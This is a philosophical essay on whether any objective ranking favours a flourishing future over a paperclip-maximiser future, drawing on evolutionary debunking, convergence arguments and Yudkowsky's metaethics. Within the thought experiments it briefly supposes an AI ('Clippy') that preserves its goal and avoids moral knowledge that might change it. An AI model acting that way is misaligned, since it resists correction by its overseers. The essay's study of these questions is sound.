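Natural selection can't have acted on anyone's ranking of whole futures, because having views about the galaxy's future didn't help our ancestors leave more children. But our valuing the things people praise in F probably has an explanation of the kind Street describes. Animals that enjoyed food and company pursued them harder. Curious animals learned where the food and the predators were. Those that resented domination may have kept more of what they gathered, and those that cared about their young had more young that survived. P offers none of the things these animals came to want. The details are speculative, but the explanations would be the same if P were the better future. By the test above, we seem about as likely to prefer F if P is better as we are if F is better.

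Clippy's preference is no better as evidence, because it comes from a mistake its makers made.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* challenges the evolutionary hypotheses that Street and Richard Joyce, another leading defender of such arguments, rely on, and questions whether natural selection produced morality at all. If culture produced it instead, a realist is not obviously better off. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, points out that moral beliefs also spread because they lead people to have more children, grow rich or conquer their neighbours, whether or not the beliefs are true. Street herself says that any good causal explanation of our values, not just a Darwinian one, raises her dilemma, provided that it covers enough of those values and doesn't mention the realist's facts.

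### Explaining the match by a third factor

Some realists think our values match the true ranking without either affecting the other, much as two clocks can agree because the same person set them both. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, says realists must explain why our normative beliefs correlate with independent truths, and proposes a "pre-established harmony". This assumes that survival, or whatever else selection promotes, is at least somewhat good. Selection gave us values that promote survival, so our values tend to favour good things, even though the goodness of survival never caused anyone to believe in it.

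Erik Wielenberg uses our mental abilities to connect our belief in rights with our having them. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, he holds that if rights exist at all, any being with certain cognitive faculties has them. Selection favoured these faculties because they are useful. They also lead people to believe that they have rights, so anyone able to form the belief has the rights.

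Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, assumes that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad. Selection made us enjoy food, sex and our children's welfare, and we came to value these things largely because we enjoy them. If the assumption is true, selection made these things good for us by making them pleasant, and made us value them in the same way. If it is false, most of our beliefs about value may well be false, including the belief that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin. A theory that predicts widespread error in that case would be correct. Skarsaune admits that this mechanism doesn't cover some evolved tendencies, such as returning harm for harm and favouring one's own group, but he thinks they have a weaker hold on us, since Christian ethics rejects the first and many people reject the second.

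Even if we accept these assumptions, they only partly support ranking F above P. If survival is good, Clippy's survival presumably counts too. If the people in F have rights, it doesn't follow that a universe with rights-holders in it is better than one without them. Skarsaune's harmony also extends to Clippy. If Clippy's makers had built it to enjoy making paperclips, they would have made the activity good for Clippy while making Clippy value it. Clippy's values and ours would then match the truth equally well, but only the truth about what is good for whom, which doesn't tell us which future is better.

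Critics have mostly attacked the assumptions. Clippy could argue that paperclips are good, that its makers happened to give it a love of paperclips, and that its values are therefore reliable. Andreas Mogensen objects that Enoch only replaces one coincidence with another. We no longer have to explain why our many values match the truth, but we do have to explain why selection promoted something good when it wasn't directed at goodness. Enoch concedes in his 2011 book that something of a miracle remains, but thinks realists can accept it.

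Selim Berker replies on the realist's behalf that everyone has to rely on their most basic abilities when defending them. We can't check our eyesight without looking at something. But when we use our eyes to study vision, we learn how light travels from a table to the retina and why an animal that saw badly would have trouble surviving. These findings support our initial trust in our eyes. By contrast, when we study the origins of our values, we find a process that would apparently have run the same way if the true ranking were reversed. McKay compares the realist to someone who learns that she is red-green colour-blind. She was entitled to believe that a wall was green before she found out, but she can't restore her confidence by looking at the wall again.

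Skarsaune shows that Street was wrong to think a realist's only alternative to luck is an evolved ability to detect value, and that a realist can consistently believe in both evolution and the goodness of pleasure. But the third-factor replies give a reason to trust our values only to people who still trust them, so they don't help someone who has begun to doubt that our values match the true ranking.

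### Can reasoning outgrow its origins?

Humans didn't evolve to do calculus, yet people have learned a great deal about it by reasoning from simpler beginnings. William FitzPatrick thinks that moral reasoning can also become independent of its evolutionary origins. On his account, we condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls because we grasp what is wrong with it, and evolution doesn't fully explain our belief that it is wrong.

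Street grants that reflection has changed our values enormously. But we can reflect on a value only by testing it against other values, and if selection distorted all of them, the values we test against are unreliable too. McKay imagines a scientist whose assistants give him inaccurate measurements and assure him that he can correct them by thinking carefully, when he could do so only if he had good data from another source.

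Mathematicians start with better data than people who rank futures. Suppose a forager saw three wolves enter a thicket and two come out. If she concluded that the thicket was empty, she would probably leave fewer descendants than someone who could subtract, and the explanation has to mention that a wolf was still there. But we can explain why loving parents had more descendants without mentioning that love is good. Someone who doubts that numbers exist might say that the wolf made the difference, not the number one, so mathematical knowledge may be less secure than it looks. Even so, simple arithmetic had to fit facts such as how many wolves remained, and nothing comparable kept simple value judgements in line with a true ranking.

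Street says much the same about astrophysics. Selection didn't favour the ability to do astrophysics, but that ability extends others that selection did favour, such as keeping track of objects. If an ability to detect value arose by pure accident, that would be as surprising as an eye arising that way.

Scanlon, who compares ethics with arithmetic, might say that his view never required an ability to detect anything. *Reason monolithism* (2023) agrees that his realism needs no tracking and so avoids the dilemma as Street states it, but argues that his realism faces another version of the dilemma.

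Other realists look for a starting point that selection can't explain. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer propose the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Selection would hardly favour sacrificing one's children's interests for strangers, so perhaps we reached the principle through reason. It would help us compare futures, because the inhabitants of F may be strangers unlike anyone we have met. But it requires only that we count everyone's good equally, and doesn't specify what that good consists of. To work that out, we would go back to our judgements about pleasure, knowledge and freedom, which selection explains rather well. McKay also asks, about a similar proposal by Russ Shafer-Landau, where such beliefs came from if not from selection. If they arose by accident, that wouldn't reliably make them true either.

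Shafer-Landau and Terence Cuneo have suggested that some moral truths are conceptual, so that anyone who fully understands "cruelty" and "wrong" can work out that cruelty is wrong. McKay replies that anyone who understands "mermaid" can work out that mermaids have tails, without learning whether mermaids exist. Even if a flourishing future is good by definition, we still have to find out whether F, described without the word "flourishing", is a flourishing future.

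### Knowing directly that pain is bad

A hedonic realist can say that we feel the badness of a burn's pain rather than infer it from beliefs that evolution gave us. Natural selection explains why burns hurt, but it can't have misled us about whether our own burns hurt.

Street asks whether a sensation could be a pain if the person who had it didn't mind it. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they feel the same sensation but that it no longer bothers them. If that is still pain, it is hard to see why it is bad for them, especially if another drug made them enjoy it. If it isn't pain, nothing counts as pain unless the person feeling it minds it, and the badness of pain depends on that person's attitude.

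Skarsaune objects that Street conflates disliking a sensation, being moved to stop it and judging that it is bad. Realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel never said that pain would be bad if nobody minded it. Skarsaune seems right, because the principle that any sensation is bad for a person who hates it could be true whatever anyone thinks of the principle, even though it applies only when someone hates a sensation.

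But this protects only a small part of the ranking from Street's argument. Even if I know directly that my headache is bad for me, I can't learn by introspection that a stranger's headache counts equally, and introspection gives me no reason to rank F above B, the universe of hedonium.

### Gloor's argument

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, doubts that there is an objective ranking to know. He argues against irreducible normativity, the idea that there are facts about what we have reason to do that go beyond everything we already endorse and can't be explained in other terms. Parfit thought we could convey the concept of such a reason only by example, such as that everyone has a reason to want to avoid agony.

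Gloor uses the term "super-reason" for a property that makes an action one we ought to do, and about which we know nothing else. For all we know, we have a super-reason to clap our hands three times every Friday. Gloor sees no point in caring about super-reasons, because the definition uses the word "ought" but leaves out everything that made us care about it.

Realists would say that their reasons are nothing like this, since we know that agony gives us a reason to avoid it. But antirealists also want to avoid agony, so they can accept every example of that kind. The realist's concept of a reason adds something only if it also applies in disputed cases, and Gloor argues that a list of undisputed examples can't settle how it applies there. If one child learns the word "game" from games with a single winner and another learns it from games that everyone wins or loses together, they may disagree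 about a new case, and there is no further fact about which of them is right. By contrast, anyone who knows some chemistry can use "H₂O" to count snowflakes as water and dry ice as something else. Gloor concludes that a realist has to offer a particular ethical theory that, like chemistry in this example, lets us apply the concept to new cases.

If Gloor is right, people can agree that torture is bad while there is no fact about whether F is better than B, or whether P is better than E. But he demands too much if he means that we must know how a word refers before it can refer to anything. People talked successfully about water for thousands of years without any chemistry, because drinking it and washing in it connected the word to the stuff. Naturalists can hope for a similar connection between "good" and whatever property it picks out. Non-naturalists who think that facts about value cause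 nothing can't, so the argument is a serious problem for them. Gloor says he has not refuted every version of irreducible normativity.

### No ranking or an unknown one

Street's argument raises a different problem from Gloor's. Nobody will ever find out how many fish were in the Atlantic when Julius Caesar died, but there was a number. Similarly, a ranking could exist that we have no means of discovering. P1 is the claim that there is no stance-independent ranking, so showing that we couldn't know one does not establish P1.

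Street goes on to reject realism, but she needs a further premise to do so, namely that we are not wrong about most of what we value. She argues that if realism is true, we probably are, and she finds that far-fetched. She concludes that truths about value depend on our attitudes, so she can still hold that breaking one's bones is bad. Anyone who uses her argument to defend P1 needs the same premise, and it fits badly with P2. If most of our value judgements are roughly right even though no stance-independent measure supports them, then a preference isn't arbitrary just because it lacks such a measure.

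Someone who stops Clippy can't be making an objective mistake if there is no objective ranking, but if there is one that nobody can discover, she might be preventing the best future there could have been. Suppose that F is better than P by some amount with probability *p*, and otherwise worse by the same amount. Then the expected gain from choosing F is 2*p* − 1 times that amount, which is zero if she has no evidence either way and sets *p* at one half. In that case she can't use the ranking to choose, and has to decide by what she and other people care about. If Clarke-Doane is right that normative knowledge doesn't settle what to do, she would still have to decide even if she knew the ranking.

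Street's argument also can't show that a paperclip future would be fine, since judging futures equally good is itself a way of ranking them. Successionists face the same problem, because natural selection can explain our admiration for intelligence and power about as easily as our love for our children. People who dismiss horror at P as an evolved reaction have to be just as suspicious of whatever makes them comfortable with it.

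## Whether capable minds would arrive at the same ranking

Nearly all human beings prefer F, the flourishing future, to P, the paperclip future, but their shared evolutionary history would explain this agreement whichever future was better. Agreement between minds with different histories would be more impressive. If humans, aliens and machines started from different values, reflected well and converged on the same ranking of futures, many people would take that as a sign that the ranking was objective. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares morality with mathematics. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who correctly work through the same theorem reach the same result. If moral truths are real in that way, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that humans and AIs will agree about values too.

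Realism doesn't require convergence, because the true ranking could be one that no mind can discover. Convergence wouldn't prove realism either, because it could have another cause. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both have to move through water, and Sekatskaya suggests that social species might come to share moral norms in much the same way. A group whose members felt free to kill one another would probably die out, so we should expect every surviving social species to have some rule against it. They would share the rule because it keeps groups alive, whether or not any stance-independent fact supports it.

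Agreement among capable minds is evidence for a true ranking only if they would be less likely to agree without one. So we need to know why they agree, as well as whether they do.

### Can a machine reflect on its goal?

Clippy, by stipulation, would still want only paperclips after full reflection. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) doubt that a dangerous superintelligence could be like this. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, from general intelligence, which covers the full range of human abilities, including asking whether a goal is worth having. They accept that instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. But a chess program with only instrumental intelligence, they argue, deals only with the board. To threaten humanity, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns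 it off, and start thinking about electricity and people.

Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to work out that killing everyone would help it win, but never that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit on its thinking is arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can think beyond the game far enough to consider killing everyone couldn't also ask whether winning matters.

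Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider all of these thoughts without accepting them. Greater intelligence, for example, makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If Clippy considered giving up paperclips to preserve ecosystems, it would need a criterion for comparing the two goals, and its only criterion is the number of paperclips. There would usually be fewer paperclips if it stopped caring about them, so it would keep its goal.

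There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger machine threatens to smash Clippy and destroy every paperclip it finds. If Clippy changes its goal to preserving ecosystems, the machine will instead maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. Clippy accepts because that way there will be more paperclips. This change of goal doesn't come from moral insight, since a similar threat could turn a lover of ecosystems into a maker of paperclips.

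The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and adopt a more fundamental standard of value. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal all along would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by that standard, not simply to maximise paperclips. He admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal, which is partly what is in dispute.

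Müller and Cannon are right that people revise their goals, but people usually have many conflicting goals to begin with. A man who gives up a career to look after his children already cared about them. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, describes moral reflection as critically examining one's own moral framework and revising it on finding inconsistencies. Clippy has only one goal, so it could reflect this way indefinitely without finding any.

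Real AIs may have more than one goal to revise. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the view that an intelligent agent serves one overriding goal, and points out that developers train AIs on texts expressing many different human values. It expects a superintelligence to keep many values, because having many makes it better at coping with an unpredictable world, and doesn't predict that such a mind would settle on one ranking. So even if Müller and Cannon are right that capable minds would revise their goals, those minds might not come to agree on a ranking.

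### What would make Clippy give up paperclips

Häggström thinks we could expect Clippy to abandon its goal on moral grounds if three claims were all true in the right form. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

- **Moral realism.** There is an objectively true morality.
- **Moral cognitivism.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what that morality is. (Philosophers usually use the word for a weaker view, that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false.)
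- **Moral internalism.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the true morality will act on it.

Without realism, there are no facts about value for Clippy to learn except what various creatures happen to value, and it could know all about human values without being moved by them. If realism is true but cognitivism isn't, P may be worse than F, but Clippy may never find out, however intelligent it is. And without internalism, Clippy could discover that P is worse and make paperclips anyway. The usual internalism, on which this discovery would give Clippy only some motivation, would not be enough to stop it, since an overwhelming desire for paperclips could outweigh a slight reluctance.

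Häggström's cognitivism may also be too weak to guarantee that Clippy would change its goal, because it implies only that Clippy *can* learn the moral truth, not that it will. If Clippy predicted that moral knowledge would turn it against paperclips, its present goal would give it a reason to avoid that knowledge. To guarantee the change, we would also need to assume that a sufficiently intelligent mind can't avoid learning the truth.

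Even then, Clippy might not build F. As Häggström notes, if hedonistic utilitarianism were the true morality, a superintelligence that acted on it would have strong reasons to turn us into hedonium.

Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out. He describes intermediate possibilities, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. We can picture an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. If almost any goal can be stable, the path can end almost anywhere, whereas under the Tall Order every path ends at the same point. In between, there might be a few endpoints, each reached from its own region of starting goals. Most humans might then end up at the same point and Clippy at a different one.

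### AIs as moral philosophers

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Adelstein gives perhaps a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Adelstein wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. It argues that humans already know many things they can't check, such as that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the visible universe. Like William FitzPatrick, Adelstein thinks human reasoning can reach truths it didn't evolve to find. Adelstein thinks the process that makes an AI superintelligent might likewise make it good at moral philosophy.

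One proposal, which Adelstein credits to Carl Shulman, is to build several superintelligences that reason in different ways. Some might trust intuitions about particular cases, and others might prefer simple theories. We would test them in mathematics, science and forecasting, where we can check the answers, and then ask the best performers about ethics. If AIs with very different methods agreed, Adelstein would count that as evidence that they had found the truth.

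This test wouldn't exclude Clippy, who would do extremely well at mathematics and forecasting. Adelstein concedes that good reasoning might only make a mind's beliefs more coherent, so a mind with the wrong starting points would stay wrong. AIs might also agree simply because they had all picked up human intuitions from human data, as Adelstein expects them to. Their agreement would then be like that of ten newspapers that printed the same agency report. Agreement between AIs that had learned nothing from humans would be much better evidence, but there are no such AIs to ask.

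### Is moral progress evidence of truth?

Human history might provide a test we can already run. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that people have become steadily more liberal because liberalism is objectively correct. He defines liberalism as treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. A passage quoted in the blog post *Testing Moral Progress* lists the issues on which he thinks attitudes have become more liberal, including war, slavery, torture, women's suffrage and colonisation. He finds it hard to think of any issue on which they have become less liberal. He thinks the change has been too fast for biological evolution to explain, and that a purely cultural explanation would need large coincidences across many societies.

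In 2020, Nathan Cofnas explained the trend toward liberal values without appealing to moral truth. Farming brought back steep hierarchies, and people at the bottom resisted because they disliked being abused. As societies grew richer and less violent, people also found it easier to empathise with one another, which made them more liberal still. Cofnas argues that if we would expect this trend with or without a true morality, it isn't evidence for one, though he doesn't claim that this refutes moral realism.

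Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, agrees that Cofnas has answered Huemer's argument for stance-independent moral facts. But he thinks the same history supports another kind of realism, in which moral truths are truths about how people can best achieve their own ends. Slaves are better off free, and because they revolt, freeing them is in their masters' long-run interest too. If morality is enlightened self-interest, people who learn this from experience are learning moral truths.

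Arvan's moral truths depend on what agents want, so they don't contradict P1, the premise that no stance-independent measure ranks futures. They also give Clippy little reason to prefer F. Clippy might keep agreements while it needed human help, but once nobody could threaten its paperclips, enlightened self-interest would lead it to make more of them.

Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill raise a similar problem in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Much moral progress happened because mistreated people organised and protested. The chickens that humans now slaughter, some 200 million a day, can't do that, and neither can people who will never exist because someone chose a different future.

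Moorhouse and MacAskill also question whether the trend is as clear as it looks. Modern values shaped us, so we would think history had moved towards better values whichever values had prevailed. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, people today might see history as a long rise towards authoritarian values. Some changes look bad even to many people today. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 over 70 billion land animals were dying in it each year.

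Huemer could reply that people who defend chickens are extending the liberal opposition to cruelty. But even if liberalism is objectively true, it doesn't rank all futures. Two liberals who agree about slavery and torture can still disagree about whether a small, wise population is better than an enormous, merely contented one.

### Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would be "mostly great", meaning futures that achieve most of the value a future could have. This alone doesn't make such a future unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. The likelihood of a mostly great future therefore depends on whether people would set out to build the best future.

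This would happen through convergence only if most people with power arrived at the correct view of what is good and were motivated to promote it. They would have to care about doing whatever is best, not just about things they already like. Someone who helps the poor only out of concern for the poor would not switch to another project after learning that it did more good, but someone who wanted to do what was best would.

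People today agree about a lot, but Moorhouse and MacAskill don't expect this to last, because people with different values will disagree more as they gain the power to pursue them. Hedonists and people who think welfare consists in getting what one wants both favour curing diseases, since health is useful on either view. With far greater powers, the hedonists might turn themselves into beings who feel constant bliss and have hardly any desires left, and the second group might see little value in that.

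**If realism is true**, reflection might lead people to the same beliefs. But a truth that doesn't depend on human wishes could be very different from what people want, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the correct view would strike most people as weird, even alien. Suppose it ranks B, the universe of hedonium, first. According to externalism, people can sincerely accept a moral claim without being motivated by it. They could then all agree that they ought to build B and still not build it, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity and don't. If internalism is true instead, believing that they ought to build B would motivate them to do it, so they might prefer not to find out whether they should.

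Greater wealth might leave people with more to spend on doing good, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which could earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. The billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that amount.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) replies in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that we should care about what a true moral claim describes, however strange it seems. If you would refuse a drink after learning that it was poisoned, you have a reason to refuse it now. But you already want to stay alive, and learning about the poison only helps you do that. An alien ranking might not serve anything you want. And even if people ought to care about it, they might not, and Moorhouse and MacAskill are predicting what people will do.

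**If realism is false**, what is good is closer to what people want, but people also have less reason to agree. According to the simplest subjectivism, a future is better if I prefer it, so agreement would require everyone else to come to share my present preferences. More sophisticated subjectivists appeal to what each person would prefer after reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill think reflection would leave too many "free parameters", questions that neither facts nor logic can settle. People must decide what welfare consists of, whether anything else matters, how to trade one good against another, and whether each additional amount of a good eventually adds less value. They must also decide how to reflect, such as how much to trust their first intuitions.

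Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with two people, call them Ana and Ben, who both become classical utilitarians. They agree that only pleasure and suffering matter, and suppose they also agree on every fact about how brains and computers produce experiences. They still have to choose which experiences to create from a vast range, including many that nobody has ever had. Ana thinks the best is a deep calm, and Ben thinks it is a rush of discovery. A hedonic realist could say that one of these contains more value. Antirealists don't think experiences have an objective quality that shows how valuable they are, so Ana and Ben may have nothing left to appeal to.

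A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that for the same energy, Ana gives calm, her favourite experience, 100 points and Ben's favourite 1 point, while Ben does the reverse. If Ana fills the universe with calm, she gets the best possible result by her standard, but Ben gets only 1 per cent of the best possible by his. If they divide the universe equally, each gets 50.5 per cent. But if a million people each have a different favourite, give every other experience 1 point, and receive equal shares, each gets barely more than 1 per cent.

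### What the future might be worth

MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 per cent of what it might be. He raised this to nearly 10 per cent because of some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent after analysing them further.

Much of the optimism comes from trade. If most people wanted a pleasant, familiar utopia and a few were total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Ana and Ben have less to gain from trading, because each values every additional galaxy as much as the last. They would do better only if they found an experience that was both calm and thrilling. Trade also creates opportunities for extortion. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten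 to torture them unless those who do care hand over resources. If people carried out such threats, the damage could outweigh the gains from trade.

Bentham's Bulldog offers lower guesses. A future that nobody guides by moral reasoning would have less than a tenth of the value of a good compromise between moral theories, and that compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. The unguided future would therefore have less than 1 per cent of the best future's value.

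Moorhouse and MacAskill think almost no convergence and very broad convergence are both more plausible than what many people expect, which is that humans would converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens. They think shared human preferences are too vague to lead Ana and Ben to the same experience. If something else did, such as much better arguments for one view, it would probably influence aliens and AIs as well.

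They recommend acting as though convergence is broad, because we could achieve more if it is. This argument is not evidence that convergence will happen. If nobody converges and you have a billionth of all power, increasing your power a hundredfold might bring the future closer to your ideal by a millionth of the total possible value. If convergence is broad, and a surviving humanity would achieve 10 per cent of the possible value, you could do as much good by raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand.

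### How much would disagreement cost?

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that because people would disagree, each would lose almost everything. If Ben gave Ana's favourite experience 90 points instead of 1, her universe would be worth 90 per cent of the maximum to him, even though they still disagreed about which experience was best.

The loss also depends on how the good features of a future combine. Suppose that by Ben's standard, Ana's universe gets each of fifty equally important features 90 per cent right. The universe achieves 90 per cent of the possible value if the features' values add up, but only 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about half of one per cent, if they multiply. Yudkowsky's examples in *Value is Fragile* support something like multiplication when a future lacks an entire component of value, such as consciousness, but they don't show that getting every component slightly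 wrong would be nearly as bad.

If antirealism is true, how a future's features combine to determine its value is also a free parameter. After reflection, some people might adopt a standard that only one exact arrangement of matter could satisfy, while others might conclude that many different futures would be nearly as good as the best. Both halves of Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument assume that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Without realism, the width of that range depends on what people value, whereas a realist can't widen it by adopting a less demanding standard. MacAskill expects to care less about what happens on a cosmic scale if minds don't converge.

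Even if Ana and Ben have very demanding standards, they agree about paperclips. Ana would prefer Ben's universe to a paperclip universe without consciousness, because 1 per cent of the value she hoped for is still better than none.

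## The reply that the word "good" already names a standard

However long Clippy reflected, it would never agree with Ana and Ben that a paperclip universe is worse than either of theirs. Yudkowsky thinks this doesn't make their preference arbitrary. When Ana asks whether F is better than P, she is using a word that already has a meaning, and by that meaning F is better. If he is right, we don't need moral realism to deny P2, the premise that a preference is arbitrary unless a stance-independent measure supports it.

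### The Pebblesorters

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* describes a species that eats, mates and works only in order to sort pebbles into heaps of the right size. The Pebblesorters' early heaps held 23 or 29 pebbles, and they couldn't explain why some sizes were correct and others weren't. Three thousand years ago a leader called Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Over the centuries, educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was wrong, and they scattered every such heap, including Biko's original. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, and even the side that had favoured 1,957 conceded.

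The correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles. Since 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103, neither is prime. Biko was mistaken, though nobody at the time could have said why, and he would still have been mistaken if every Pebblesorter had agreed with him. Some philosophers in the story, the Heap Relativists, wrongly think the long history of disagreement proves that nothing makes a heap of 91 incorrect.

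Their opponents, who are about to build AIs, make a different mistake. They assume that any sufficiently intelligent machine will make correct heaps, because a mind that wanted heaps of 8 would be too stupid to be dangerous. One reader commented that a superintelligence would easily work out that its makers meant prime numbers. It probably would, but that wouldn't necessarily make it sort pebbles, just as anyone who reads the story can work out the rule without starting to follow it.

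Yudkowsky thinks goodness is like this for us. We recognise many good things without being able to state a rule that covers them all, and we sometimes discover that we were wrong about one.

### What "better" already means

In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky imagines three people who find a pie in unclaimed territory at the same moment and disagree about how to divide it. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks each should get a third, and Xannon thinks a fair division would take everyone's ideas of fairness into account. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. If "fair" meant only "whatever everyone thinks is fair", there would be nothing to have an opinion about, just as nobody could form a view about "fzeem" if told only that it means "whatever everyone thinks is fzeem". The word must already be about something, and in this simple case it is about equal shares. Yancy is no more cheating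 by using the word this way than a mathematician who uses "number" to mean numbers, though Zaire may complain that Yancy has defined it to suit himself.

"Good" covers many things. Yudkowsky borrows a list from the philosopher William Frankena that includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*, denies that goodness is anything over and above such things. He thinks it seems to be something extra because our minds attach the same label to all of them, and because no single item on the list defines it. He also thinks we aren't asking a real question if we ask what makes happiness good while setting aside every standard of goodness. He replies "Look to the living child" to anyone who wants a deeper justification for pulling a child off a railway line.

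The Pebblesorters' word for what they ought to do, which Yudkowsky writes as "p-right", refers to a different standard. Splitting a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 is p-right, but it isn't right. Making music is often good, but it isn't p-good, because it doesn't sort pebbles. Humans and Pebblesorters can agree about all of this. They have been asking different questions, so their answers don't conflict.

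Someone may still ask whether it is *really* better to do what is right than what is p-right. "Better" refers to our standard, so the answer is yes. If a Pebblesorter asks which is p-better, the answer is sorting pebbles, which doesn't contradict our answer. Yudkowsky can therefore say sincerely that humans are better than Pebblesorters, because humans care about sentient lives.

Yudkowsky treats "arbitrary" in the same way. We call a choice arbitrary when we expect a justification for it and there isn't one. By that standard, Clippy's devotion to paperclips is arbitrary. Clippy may notice that our choices lack something it looks for in its own, which Yudkowsky calls "clippyflurph", but lacking it doesn't make a choice arbitrary. The lives of the people in F justify our preference for it.

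### How "good" keeps its meaning when values change

The simplest form of subjectivism is that "good" means "what I value". Suppose a pill would make everyone value only paperclips. According to this theory, a future full of paperclips would become good once everyone had taken it. Handing out pills would then be an easy way to make the future go well, which almost nobody believes.

Subjectivists can avoid this result by treating "good" as a rigid term, one that picks out the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe. "The tallest person" is not rigid, because it would pick out someone else if that person had never been born. The usual example of a rigid term, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is "water", the word in Williamson's comparison. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* explains, we would say that a planet with XYZ instead of H₂O in its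 rivers has no water. The liquid in our own lakes determines what our word refers to, so we use it for H₂O wherever we go.

In the same way, our values could determine which standard "good" refers to without being part of that standard. When we describe the world after everyone has taken the pill, we still use "good" with its present meaning, so joy is still good in that world and P is still nearly worthless. The people there would say "paperclips are good", and they would be right, because their word "good" would refer to a different standard. Carlsmith's example in *Subjectivism and moral authority* is that you can truly say "joy would still be good even if I valued clipping".

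Yudkowsky uses a similar test to separate morality from personal taste. If I came to prefer almonds to walnuts, it would be right for me to choose the almond ice cream, so my taste is part of what justifies the choice. But if I stopped caring about a child on the railway line, it would still be wrong to leave the child there. My concern causes me to help, but it doesn't make helping right. Similarly, a calculator shows 5 because of what its transistors do, but the person who typed in 2 + 3 was asking about numbers.

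Yudkowsky doesn't like the term "rigid designation". He says he cares about fairness itself, not the word "fair", and that a person who thinks of geometry on hearing the word "numbers" hasn't said anything false. This helps answer the complaint that a fact about English can't be a reason to save anyone, because the reason to save a child is that the child will live, and we only use English to state that reason.

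On this account, "F is better than P" is true whatever anyone thinks of it, just as 91 is not prime whatever Biko thought. Yudkowsky has described his view as "real and objective, just not universal". Williamson would probably accept it as realism, and Street would not, because human attitudes select the standard that "good" refers to. Whether we call the view realism makes little difference to the argument about arbitrariness. Those who put forward P1 mean that nothing outside us and Clippy favours our standard over Clippy's. We can grant this and still say that we have reasons for our preference.

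### The same argument in Clippy's language

A commenter on *Inseparably Right* pointed out that the same argument would work for a paperclip maximiser. If it began to have doubts about morality, we could tell it that "good" means "maximizes paperclips" and that it needn't look any further. Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky had defined about six billion kinds of rightness, one for each person then alive. Yudkowsky answered that coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal for what an AI should aim at, was meant to avoid "being a jerk" to people with different values, not to make them all agree. Critics like these see the account as moral relativism.

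Yudkowsky's view does differ from ordinary relativism. A relativist would say that making paperclips is right *for Clippy*, whereas Yudkowsky denies that it is right for anyone. But he and the relativist could agree about what Clippy values, will do and would say, so they differ mainly in how they describe the same facts.

Carlsmith makes this point about rigid reference in general. Everything we can say about your use of "good" we can also say about Clippy's, and once we set aside both points of view, nothing in reality favours either. I think he is right. If "good" means "what we value", it is a matter of luck that F is the better future. Rigid reference makes F necessarily better than P, but then it is a matter of luck that we care which future is better. Yudkowsky accepts this. He expects that humans are the only creatures for a very long way around who are built to do what is right,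 and he calls this a moral miracle but not a causal one.

None of this establishes P2. Anyone who calls our preference arbitrary because Clippy could give a parallel argument is asking for reasons that would move every possible agent. No preference could meet that demand, as the example of the observer with no values showed.

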